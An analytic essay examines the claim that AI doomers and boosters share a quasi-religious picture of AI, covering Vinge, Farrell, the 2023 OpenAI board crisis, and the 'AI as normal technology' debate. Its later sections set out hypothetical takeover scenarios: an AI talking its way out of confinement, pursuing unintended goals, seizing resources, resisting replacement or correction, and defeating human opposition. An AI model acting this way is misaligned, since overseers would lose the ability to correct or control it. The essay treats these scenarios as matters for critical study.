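# AI as a quasi-religious object: the claim that AI doomers and AI boosters are mirror images

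## Doomers, boosters and the claim that they are alike

Public argument about artificial intelligence often sorts people into doomers, who fear that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and boosters, who expect enormous benefits from it and want it soon. Critics of both camps call them mirror images, arguing that both see AI as a single thing of almost unlimited power and differ only in whether they dread or welcome it. Many of these critics add that both camps hold this view much as believers hold a religion. The comparison became common at the end of 2023, when a fight on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the dispute between the camps front-page news.

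### Superintelligence and existential risk

Much of the quarrel between doomers and boosters concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Definitions vary in how much they require. IEEE's *Hyper-intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' society, gives a common wording, that the system must greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, requires only that it outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. *Superintelligent*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets a stricter standard, under which the machine must be better than every human by a wide margin in every cognitive domain, or else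 perform as well as the domain permits. The exception covers tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where no intelligence can beat a careful human, so even this definition falls short of omnipotence.

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means something less advanced. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving under machines they can never remove. Some writers stretch the idea further. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres points out that for Nick Bostrom, who wrote a standard book on superintelligence, it might be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost the chance to transform its own biology. Talk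 of existential risk can therefore also express a hope about the future.

### The labels

Strictly speaking, a doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, but the word is often an insult. Torres writes that accelerationists use it against anyone who urges caution, along with "decel", which is short for "decelerationist" and presumably a play on "incel". Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter post from the time of the board fight, groups "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" together as names for people it calls "panic-oriented" and "fantasy-prone". Some people accept the name. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao describes meeting self-identified doomers while reporting a book on OpenAI.

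A booster promotes AI as a source of very large benefits and wants companies to build it and people to adopt it quickly. The word is used mostly by critics and suggests salesmanship; the people it describes tend to prefer "optimist". Some journalists write "boomer" instead because it rhymes with "doomer".

Accelerationists are boosters who believe on principle that AI development should go faster. Their best-known movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on the name of effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, posts as "Beff Jezos" and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or close to it. In Torres's reconstruction, Verdon argues that the universe tends towards disorder and that life and intelligence speed this up by consuming energy, so people should build whatever lets civilisation consume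 more of it, above all AGI. Torres objects that this derives what ought to happen from what does happen. Adherents call themselves accelerationists with pride, but critics also use the word as a reproach, and Torres ties it to Nick Land, a far-right philosopher who wrote about the disintegration of the human species.

"AI safety advocate" is the broadest of these terms. It covers anyone who works to reduce severe risks from AI, including many who think catastrophe is unlikely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, along with the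 right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser. Their reasons varied. The complaint Hardin quotes from the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is about AI that grooms children and sells advertisements, not about extinction. Another signatory, the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal, said that the discussion should not be cast as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

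Individuals are as hard to sort into camps as the coalition is. The Economist's November 2023 article *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* did much to popularise the idea of two camps. It loosely defines a doomer as anyone who believes that AI, "left unchecked", poses an existential risk and who wants stricter rules. It counts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the doomers, and puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at the front of the opposing camp, the boomers, with the researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as apparent sympathisers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to belong to both camps, since he asked Congress for regulation while pushing his company to build stronger models. In May 2023 some 350 scientists and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-line warning of a "risk of extinction"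 from AI, but none of those companies paused its own work.

The same article also gives a commercial explanation for the split. The firms on the worried side tended to be early leaders with plenty of money and proprietary models, which strict rules might protect. Those on the other side were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and favoured open-source software. If commercial position explains much of the split, comparing the two sides as faiths misses part of what divides them.

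### One essay, two futures

Most accounts trace both camps to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, Vinge dates his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to a 1983 magazine column. He set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

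The core of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Suppose a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. In 1965 Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that each round would probably take less time than the last, and called the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" the "Singularity".

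AI was only one of Vinge's routes to the Singularity. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers through better interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he also described a future in which hardware progress levels off, nothing ever wakes up, and the world settles into a golden age that is also an end of progress. He firmly believed that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because the economic and military advantages are so great that a country which bans the work merely lets someone else get there first. He was just as pessimistic about keeping such a machine locked up, arguing that a mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that set it free.

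Vinge presents both human extinction and immortality as possible outcomes and does not choose between them. Extinction is perhaps not the most frightening possibility in the essay. In the closing pages he concludes that the new era would be too strange for "the classical frame of good and evil", and he cites with approval the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes" once it has outgrown our comprehension.

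Later writers chose a side. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was hopeful in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted the singularity for 2045. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that Kurzweil expected humans to become immortal, spread intelligence through the universe and eventually merge into God. An unkind critic called this "the Rapture of the Nerds".

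Yudkowsky, who was deeply influenced by Vinge's ideas, spent some years trying to bring about superintelligence before he came to fear it. He founded the rationalist movement, a community based online and in California that set out to improve human reasoning and stop AI from destroying humankind. He worried that a superhuman machine would not act in human interests and could escape any limits people placed on it. Yet his forecast is also conditional. He and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future", a phrase quoted in the law and security journal Lawfare, if AI goes right, and extinction if it goes wrong.

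### The OpenAI board crisis

For years this was a disagreement among a few thousand people. Then, on Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Investors and employees spent the weekend trying to get him back. The board named an interim chief executive instead, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. By 21 November OpenAI had decided to rehire him.

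The board had given almost no explanation for firing Altman, beyond saying that it did not believe he was communicating honestly with it. Reporters looked to the conflict between the two camps for an explanation. According to *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*, a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald, the affair drew attention to a longtime rift between people who saw AI as the business opportunity of a generation and those who thought moving too fast could be dangerous. Two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the rationalist and effective altruist movements. A third, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was increasingly worried about the technology, though he also resented his reduced role in the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) within three days of the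 firing. Early the next year, a Prospect columnist described doomers and accelerationists to general readers as "two rival schools of thought".

The later record supports only part of this story. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale was working for a committee of the new board, which had an interest in that conclusion. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that two months later the new directors still rejected their predecessors' allegation that safety concerns had made the firing necessary.

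*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports testimony about the firing from the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, which concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reporters had counted both among those who feared AI, but in these accounts their complaint is about trust. The two explanations partly overlap, because the board existed to oversee a company that had promised to build AGI safely, and directors could not do that if they could not rely on the chief executive's word. Hao still reads the firing as one round in a long clash between boomers and doomers over how fast to build and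 release the technology. But the episode is stronger evidence that the public was ready for a story about two camps than that the two camps fought a battle.

### Farrell's "religious schism"

Farrell's essay in The Economist is an early popular statement of the whole comparison. It appeared in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, under a headline that likened the rift in AI to a religious schism. Farrell begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct it. The economist Friedrich Hayek later enjoyed describing how this "religion of the engineers" broke up into feuding sects. Farrell argues that AI's engineers now have a schism of their own, between a sect that worships progress and one that lives in terror of godlike forces. He calls both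 sects accidental by-products of science fiction and traces them to Vinge.

Farrell compares the rationalists' debates about future intelligences to medieval scholastics' disputes about the nature of angels, with amateur game theory in place of Aristotle's logic. He also retells "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. He calls it a modern Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

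Farrell's example of the opposite sect is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published that October, which he calls "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress". Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe". Andreessen also writes "I am here to bring the good news", calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and a "universal problem solver", and describes deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". He puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he considers a six-decade campaign of demoralisation, and he closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with Beff Jezos. A sympathetic reader, whose comment appears above the copy on Andreessen's Substack, wondered whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

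The repeated "we believe" shows that Andreessen wrote in the form of a creed, but the creed has less to do with AI than the number of repetitions suggests. Only a handful of these sentences mention artificial intelligence, and most concern markets, prices, energy, population or personal virtues such as courage. Andreessen also writes "we are not Utopians" and says that he believes in neither Utopia nor Apocalypse. It is debatable how much this disclaimer counts, since he also promises to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

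Farrell's history also simplifies his sources. In his account, Vinge said that the future would be delightful if machines enhanced human intelligence and awful if they displaced it. Vinge had hoped enhancement would be safe, but came to doubt it because he thought enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" and humans have a long-evolved tendency toward deadly competition.

Farrell is most troubled by the schism's effect on everyone else. He writes that the main event at the British government's AI summit in November 2023 was about existential risk and the technology's transformative promise, while other questions went to a sideshow, the "AI Fringe". The technology writer Rachel Coldicutt had to organise a "Fringe of the Fringe" for people who wanted to talk about communities, transparency and power. Farrell grants that many people concerned with AI risk recognise other problems,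 and that Andreessen used to argue with more nuance. He blames the schism, which he compares to a black hole for attention.

Others have since put the comparison more bluntly. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes optimists and doomers as awaiting the same Singularity, with superintelligence as a "quasi-magical entity". In the 2025 Democracy Now! interview, Hao speaks of an "AGI religion" with two factions, one expecting utopia and the other destruction. She says both believe that AGI is possible and coming soon, and both conclude that they should be the ones to control it. She uses the word "quasi-religious" because when she asked members of each faction how exactly their future would come about, they could not tell her.

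### The argument in five premises

Farrell, Hao and the others rarely set their case out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Both camps treat AI as one entity of almost unlimited power, where the critics see many different products made by many different firms.
2. The entity is so loosely defined that it takes whatever hopes and fears people bring to it. The usual name for this is projection: people attribute to AI qualities that come from their own hopes and fears more than from evidence about the technology.
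3. Holding such a view is religious in kind. Nobody has to worship anything for this to be true. The charge is that the view is a secular religion, a body of belief without gods that does for its holders what a religion does.
4. The camps therefore share the belief that matters and differ only in their attitude to it. This is the mirror-image claim itself.
5. The shared picture distorts public debate, for instance by drawing attention away from what AI systems already do to people.

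Despite the "therefore" in the fourth line, the premises are independent of each other, so refuting one would not be enough to clear both camps. Two engineers may agree that a new reactor will release enormous energy but disagree about whether the containment will hold. They share the belief that matters, and it isn't religious. Two groups may also both be religious and yet believe different things, as Catholics and Buddhists do. A precise definition of superintelligence would answer the complaint about projection, but people could still picture superintelligence as a single being with no limits. And even if everything the doomers and the boosters said about a future superintelligence turned out to be correct, talking about it might still distract from the present harms that worry the columnist in Prospect, such as a biased system that decides on welfare benefits.

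## AI imagined as a single all-powerful entity

People use AI in the form of separate systems, such as chatbots, translation programs, chess engines and face-matching software. To describe these as one being that might save or destroy the world, a writer has to take several steps. The writer has to treat the many systems as one thing, "AI", their many abilities as one quantity, intelligence, and intelligence as power over the world. The writer also has to treat a tool that firms run as an agent with its own goals, and great power as unlimited power. The critics' first premise is true only to the extent that doomers and boosters take these steps. In the leading texts, they take some of them, argue at length for others, and mostly reject the idea that AI's power would be unlimited.

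The obvious doomer text to test is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with the book's long online supplement. The most detailed hopeful text is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The Economist had counted Amodei among the doomers, but he rejects the word in the essay and writes that most people underestimate "just how radical the upside of AI could be".

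### Many systems, one name

The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. He and his colleagues needed a name for a varied set of problems and wanted to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. Today the label covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender thinks grouping them under one name is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that a single technology does all of this.

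Lumping different AI abilities together is now partly justified, because a single large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can translate, summarise, write software and prove theorems. But Andreessen claims far more than that when he calls AI a "universal problem solver".

Yudkowsky and Soares also group very different things together, but they do so openly and by function. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the supplement, they compare the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles work very differently inside, but all convert some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market, the chess program Stockfish and a human brain all do some of the work of intelligence. They are still different things, and the book's warning doesn't cover everything marketed as AI. Its central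 claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, is about an artificial superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, also narrows the subject to one kind of model, "likely similar to today's LLMs in form". He imagines millions of copies of it working at once, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This describes many AIs rather than a single entity, although he adds that the copies could all work together if needed.

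### Many abilities, one quantity

Popular accounts of superintelligence often place minds on a line, with animals near the bottom, humans higher and AI far above them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence "is not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". Similarly, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites about a dozen works that dispute the two ideas behind the term AGI, intelligence and generality.

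Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is acting to bring about a particular outcome. They argue that prediction has an objective measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. If the forecaster's score is the probability given to the true outcome, an honest report scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when the report is honest (*q* = *p*). Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a forecast about colour and rain also gets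 the same total score whether it is treated as one question or two.

Steering has no such score. Two equally skilled generals may want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is roughly that anyone who pursues some outcomes over others without waste acts as if they had probabilities for beliefs and a "utility function" that trades outcomes off against each other. Experience can correct the beliefs but not the utility function.

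This mathematics lets an examiner rank two forecasters who answer the same questions. It does not show that the better weather forecaster will also be better at predicting elections, and the examples in the supplement suggest the opposite, since Stockfish is superb at chess and useless at everything else. Whether skill spreads from one field to another is an empirical question about how large models develop. The argument for catastrophe may not require skill to spread this way. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* Yudkowsky and Soares write that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may suffice for a decisive advantage.

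Amodei openly treats intelligence as one quantity. The powerful AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields "in terms of pure intelligence", and he proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists study the returns to labour or capital. Altman, by contrast, has written as if AI could become superhuman at some abilities before others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which he expects AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

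*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their reasoning bizarre. It argues that intelligence may have many dimensions, but people can still rank minds, and any reader is smarter than a mouse. The mouse is an easy case because people surpass it on almost every dimension anyone would count. Ranking is harder when each side is better at some things, as with humans and AI systems in late 2026.

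### From intelligence to power

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes the speech as an example of language that distorts AI policy, and attributes both utopian hype and panic over rogue minds to the same broken metaphors. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superhuman AI, also says the idea that "intelligence = power" underlies the race between companies and between nations. It does not dispute that idea, but argues that the racers are wrong to expect to hold the power themselves, because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence.

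People who fear AI usually support the equation by pointing to human control over other animals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gathers many such statements, including "humans control tigers not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter". Some of the statements rely on a definition rather than evidence. According to one, humans could not understand superintelligences because "by definition, they are smarter than us", and therefore could not control them.

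Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference. They write that AI's effects depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that humans acquired theirs by mastering tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they give the example of a savanna-dweller who travels to the present. However good their brain, this person could not predict elections, because they would lack the polling data and the training. Since AI is one of our tools, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

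*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that this is true only by definition, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the human team. It cites chess as a precedent. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a human and a computer and maintained for years that they beat the strongest computer playing alone. By around 2013, according to the paper, the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the chess example as a special case in which speed of calculation decides the result.

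The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also argues against equating intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he argues that the world's most powerful people are not its cleverest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants this but notes that powerful people hire physicists. One of Patel's readers objected that a lone human on the savannah isn't powerful but a large enough group is, and that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share memories.

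*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from the argument that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans, then concedes that "intelligence" may not be the best explanation of the control humans have. He notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. But AI systems could form groups and use technology too. Put this way, the argument that intelligence leads to power relies on an analogy with a real precedent, the way humans gained control. That took many thousands of years, though, and an AI would begin in a world where people already own the laboratories, the money and the power stations.

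### From tool to agent

Much of the fear depends on AI having aims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently able AI will have them, because very good prediction takes planning. Someone who wants to predict the physical world, for example, has to design experiments, and has to change plans if the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. They conclude that a superhuman machine that only predicts and never steers could not exist, and so is not a safe option.

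Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the case for AI doom builds its conclusion into its premise. If intelligence includes steering by definition, then every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict commute times but cannot clear the traffic. Steering also needs feedback, memory, persistent goals and a means of acting.

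The objection works against the definition but doesn't answer the argument about magnets, which concerns how good predictors have to operate. Still, a system can steer through an experiment without wanting anything after it ends. Stockfish chooses moves to reach checkmate but has no goals outside the game. It takes a further argument to show that a system that steers within a task will also have lasting goals outside it. The other ingredients on Reason's list have become less of an obstacle, since firms now routinely give language models memory, software tools and long assignments.

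Amodei treats AI as a partly independent agent. He insists that it should count as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs its own experiments, not "merely a tool to analyze data". But in his account it carries out its tasks as "a smart employee would", asking for clarification as necessary, so its goals still come from an employer. Some boosters deny that AI is an agent at all. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", which both describes AI and recommends keeping control of it.

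### Unlimited power, and Amodei's list of limits

Some writers do describe AI as all-powerful. *On Controllability of AI* quotes one who calls superhuman intelligences "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". Heninger and Johnson (2023), who work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power to be "practically unbounded". Among boosters, Andreessen promises to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that some authors treat AGI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave pure progress.

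Yudkowsky and Soares accept that physics would limit a superintelligence, so the power they attribute to it falls well short of the omnipotence that medieval theologians attributed to God. *Resources for Chapter 6*, another part of the supplement, mentions that the book answers the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break physical laws. Their case that the limit on its abilities is very high rests largely on speed. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Even if doing the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is a reasoned estimate of how fast a machine could think, but it leaves open what the machine could accomplish while everything outside the computer moves at its usual pace.

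That gap is Amodei's subject. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust", he writes, and he lists five things that would hold back even a country of geniuses:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
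- **Complexity.** No intelligence could see much further ahead than today's computers in a chaotic system, such as three bodies that orbit one another.
- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and a well-behaved AI would not break laws to get round either.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

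He does not think these limits are fixed. Greater intelligence might make it possible to learn in a dish what used to require live animals, design a better accelerator, or help reform clinical trials, so that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". He thinks important biological discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could come at ten times the present rate or more. His evidence is that the same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, and that many could have been made years earlier. CRISPR had been known in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used for gene editing.

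Amodei expects powerful AI to have an enormous effect, but gives reasons why it would not be instant or unlimited. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on AI's risks, starts from the same definition of powerful AI, so he bases both his hopes and his fears on the same picture of AI with limits.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the fullest alternative to thinking of AI as an entity. Its opening includes a short version of the mirror-image claim, that utopian and dystopian visions of AI share "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the, phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it.

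The main argument distinguishes between methods, applications and adoption, which talk of "AI progress" treats as one thing. Methods are what researchers invent, such as language models. Applications are products that use those methods, such as a code editor with a built-in model. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Each moves at its own pace. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan describes the obstacles. Products have to be reliable as well as capable, users have to learn, and factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan also notes that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software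 would outperform them within five years, whereas forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades.

If benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and not when a laboratory develops it, then a model has no power of its own to unleash. In the follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI systems are external, so an AI could not remove them by redesigning itself. This is why they barely discuss self-improvement, and why they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous cost, for reasons other than a lack of clever software. Amodei accepts nearly the same list of obstacles, but disagrees with them about whether more intelligence can reduce those obstacles, and how soon.

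The argument from adoption only describes how slowly willing customers take up a product. An AI that acted against people's wishes would not wait for institutions such as hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic case and their safety case are largely separate and that a reader may accept one without the other. The safety case is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Slow adoption is not evidence for or against that claim.

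Critics have attacked the essay on several grounds. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually but argues that AI still differs in kind from earlier technologies, because those helped people think or act and AI does the thinking itself. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* questions the label because Narayanan himself foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most big decisions. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of AI, also objects to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, though a less noticeable one.

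Narayanan and Kapoor have also described their thesis as "almost tautological" and told readers that no new breakthrough should make them doubt it. That protects the view from a good deal of evidence, but their essay makes two predictions that could fail. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant humans with training, data and software, and that extra computation would add little to forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

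### From capability to catastrophe

Doomers can answer the charge that they imagine an all-powerful being by saying that their argument doesn't require one. The chess program Stockfish is not all-powerful, but it can beat any human player. An AI that could overcome any human opposition would likewise be enough to cause disaster, even if there were many things it couldn't do.

They can also say that every forecast leaves out details. An economist who forecasts next year's growth ignores nearly every individual shop and factory. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their views apply to "the whole umbrella of technologies" that people call AI, which is the same lumping that Bender objects to. Omitting details does harm only when they would change the answer, and the number of powerful AI systems might. If rival firms build many systems with different aims, some could help people contain the others.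 But if the systems cooperate, or one gets far ahead, their number matters little.

Laid out in order, the argument from capability to catastrophe has six links.

1. Someone builds a system that is much better than people at most mental work. Writers argue for this from the speed of hardware and the progress of AI so far.
2. The system pursues ends over long periods. The argument is that difficult work requires planning.
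3. Its ends are not the ones people wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares put the reason in five words, "Accuracy converges; steering does not": training corrects false beliefs against reality, but no comparable score exists for good aims.
4. It tries to gain resources. Most goals require energy and computing equipment, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a scenario in which AIs level cities to make room for data centres.
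5. It defeats the people who try to stop it.
6. People never regain control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Bostrom's view that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

Great power first matters at the fifth link. Writers who define a superintelligence as something that can escape any constraint assume what they should be showing. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for this ability, citing an AI's speed, its capacity to be copied, and historical cases in which groups with modest advantages in technology and planning dominated others. Their example, the Spanish conquistadors, is less simple than they suggest, because the Spaniards in Mexico were also helped by thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. An AI might find human allies too, but its success would then depend as much on politics as on intelligence.

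The last link is a stronger claim than the fifth and usually gets less argument. A system that wins once will not necessarily win for ever, and Bostrom's sentence already assumes a system strong enough to stop every later attempt. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answer to the third could change the answers to the other two, because weaker systems that misbehave would give people some warning and some practice.

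Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the risk may turn out to have been zero all along. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurement settled which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different because it reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats misalignment as more like the war. On either view, a person can take the risk seriously without believing in an all-powerful AI.

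### What AI can and cannot do in late 2026

AI systems now do original work in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites new proofs for problems people had worked on for years, and an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Success of this kind does not give an AI any control over people or things. It also does not refute Narayanan, who distinguishes in his slides between tasks limited by computation, such as chess, and those limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and claims that most tasks are not like chess. Mathematics may simply be another task limited by computation. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that theorem proving was never just a matter of speed, and neither was predicting the structure of proteins, where accuracy rose from about 40 to about 90 per cent once DeepMind's AlphaFold replaced human methods.

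High exam scores can also mislead. Narayanan's slides mention a study in which AI passed the bar exam, and add that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The slides also list hallucination, where AI confidently states falsehoods, as a problem in legal work.

AI has done less well at open-ended work, where success is hard to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and the rest. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with improved models, which may do better. Such uneven results fit badly with the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that is higher or lower than ours. But they do not rule out the danger Yudkowsky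 and Soares warn of, which might require AI to surpass us in only a few respects.

### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and Narayanan now describe their position in terms that sound less like normality. In *The missing quadrant*, they and Rishi Bommasani announce a research organisation, STABL, and call advanced AI a transformative technology whose capabilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They place the debate on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously people take the bottlenecks in its way.

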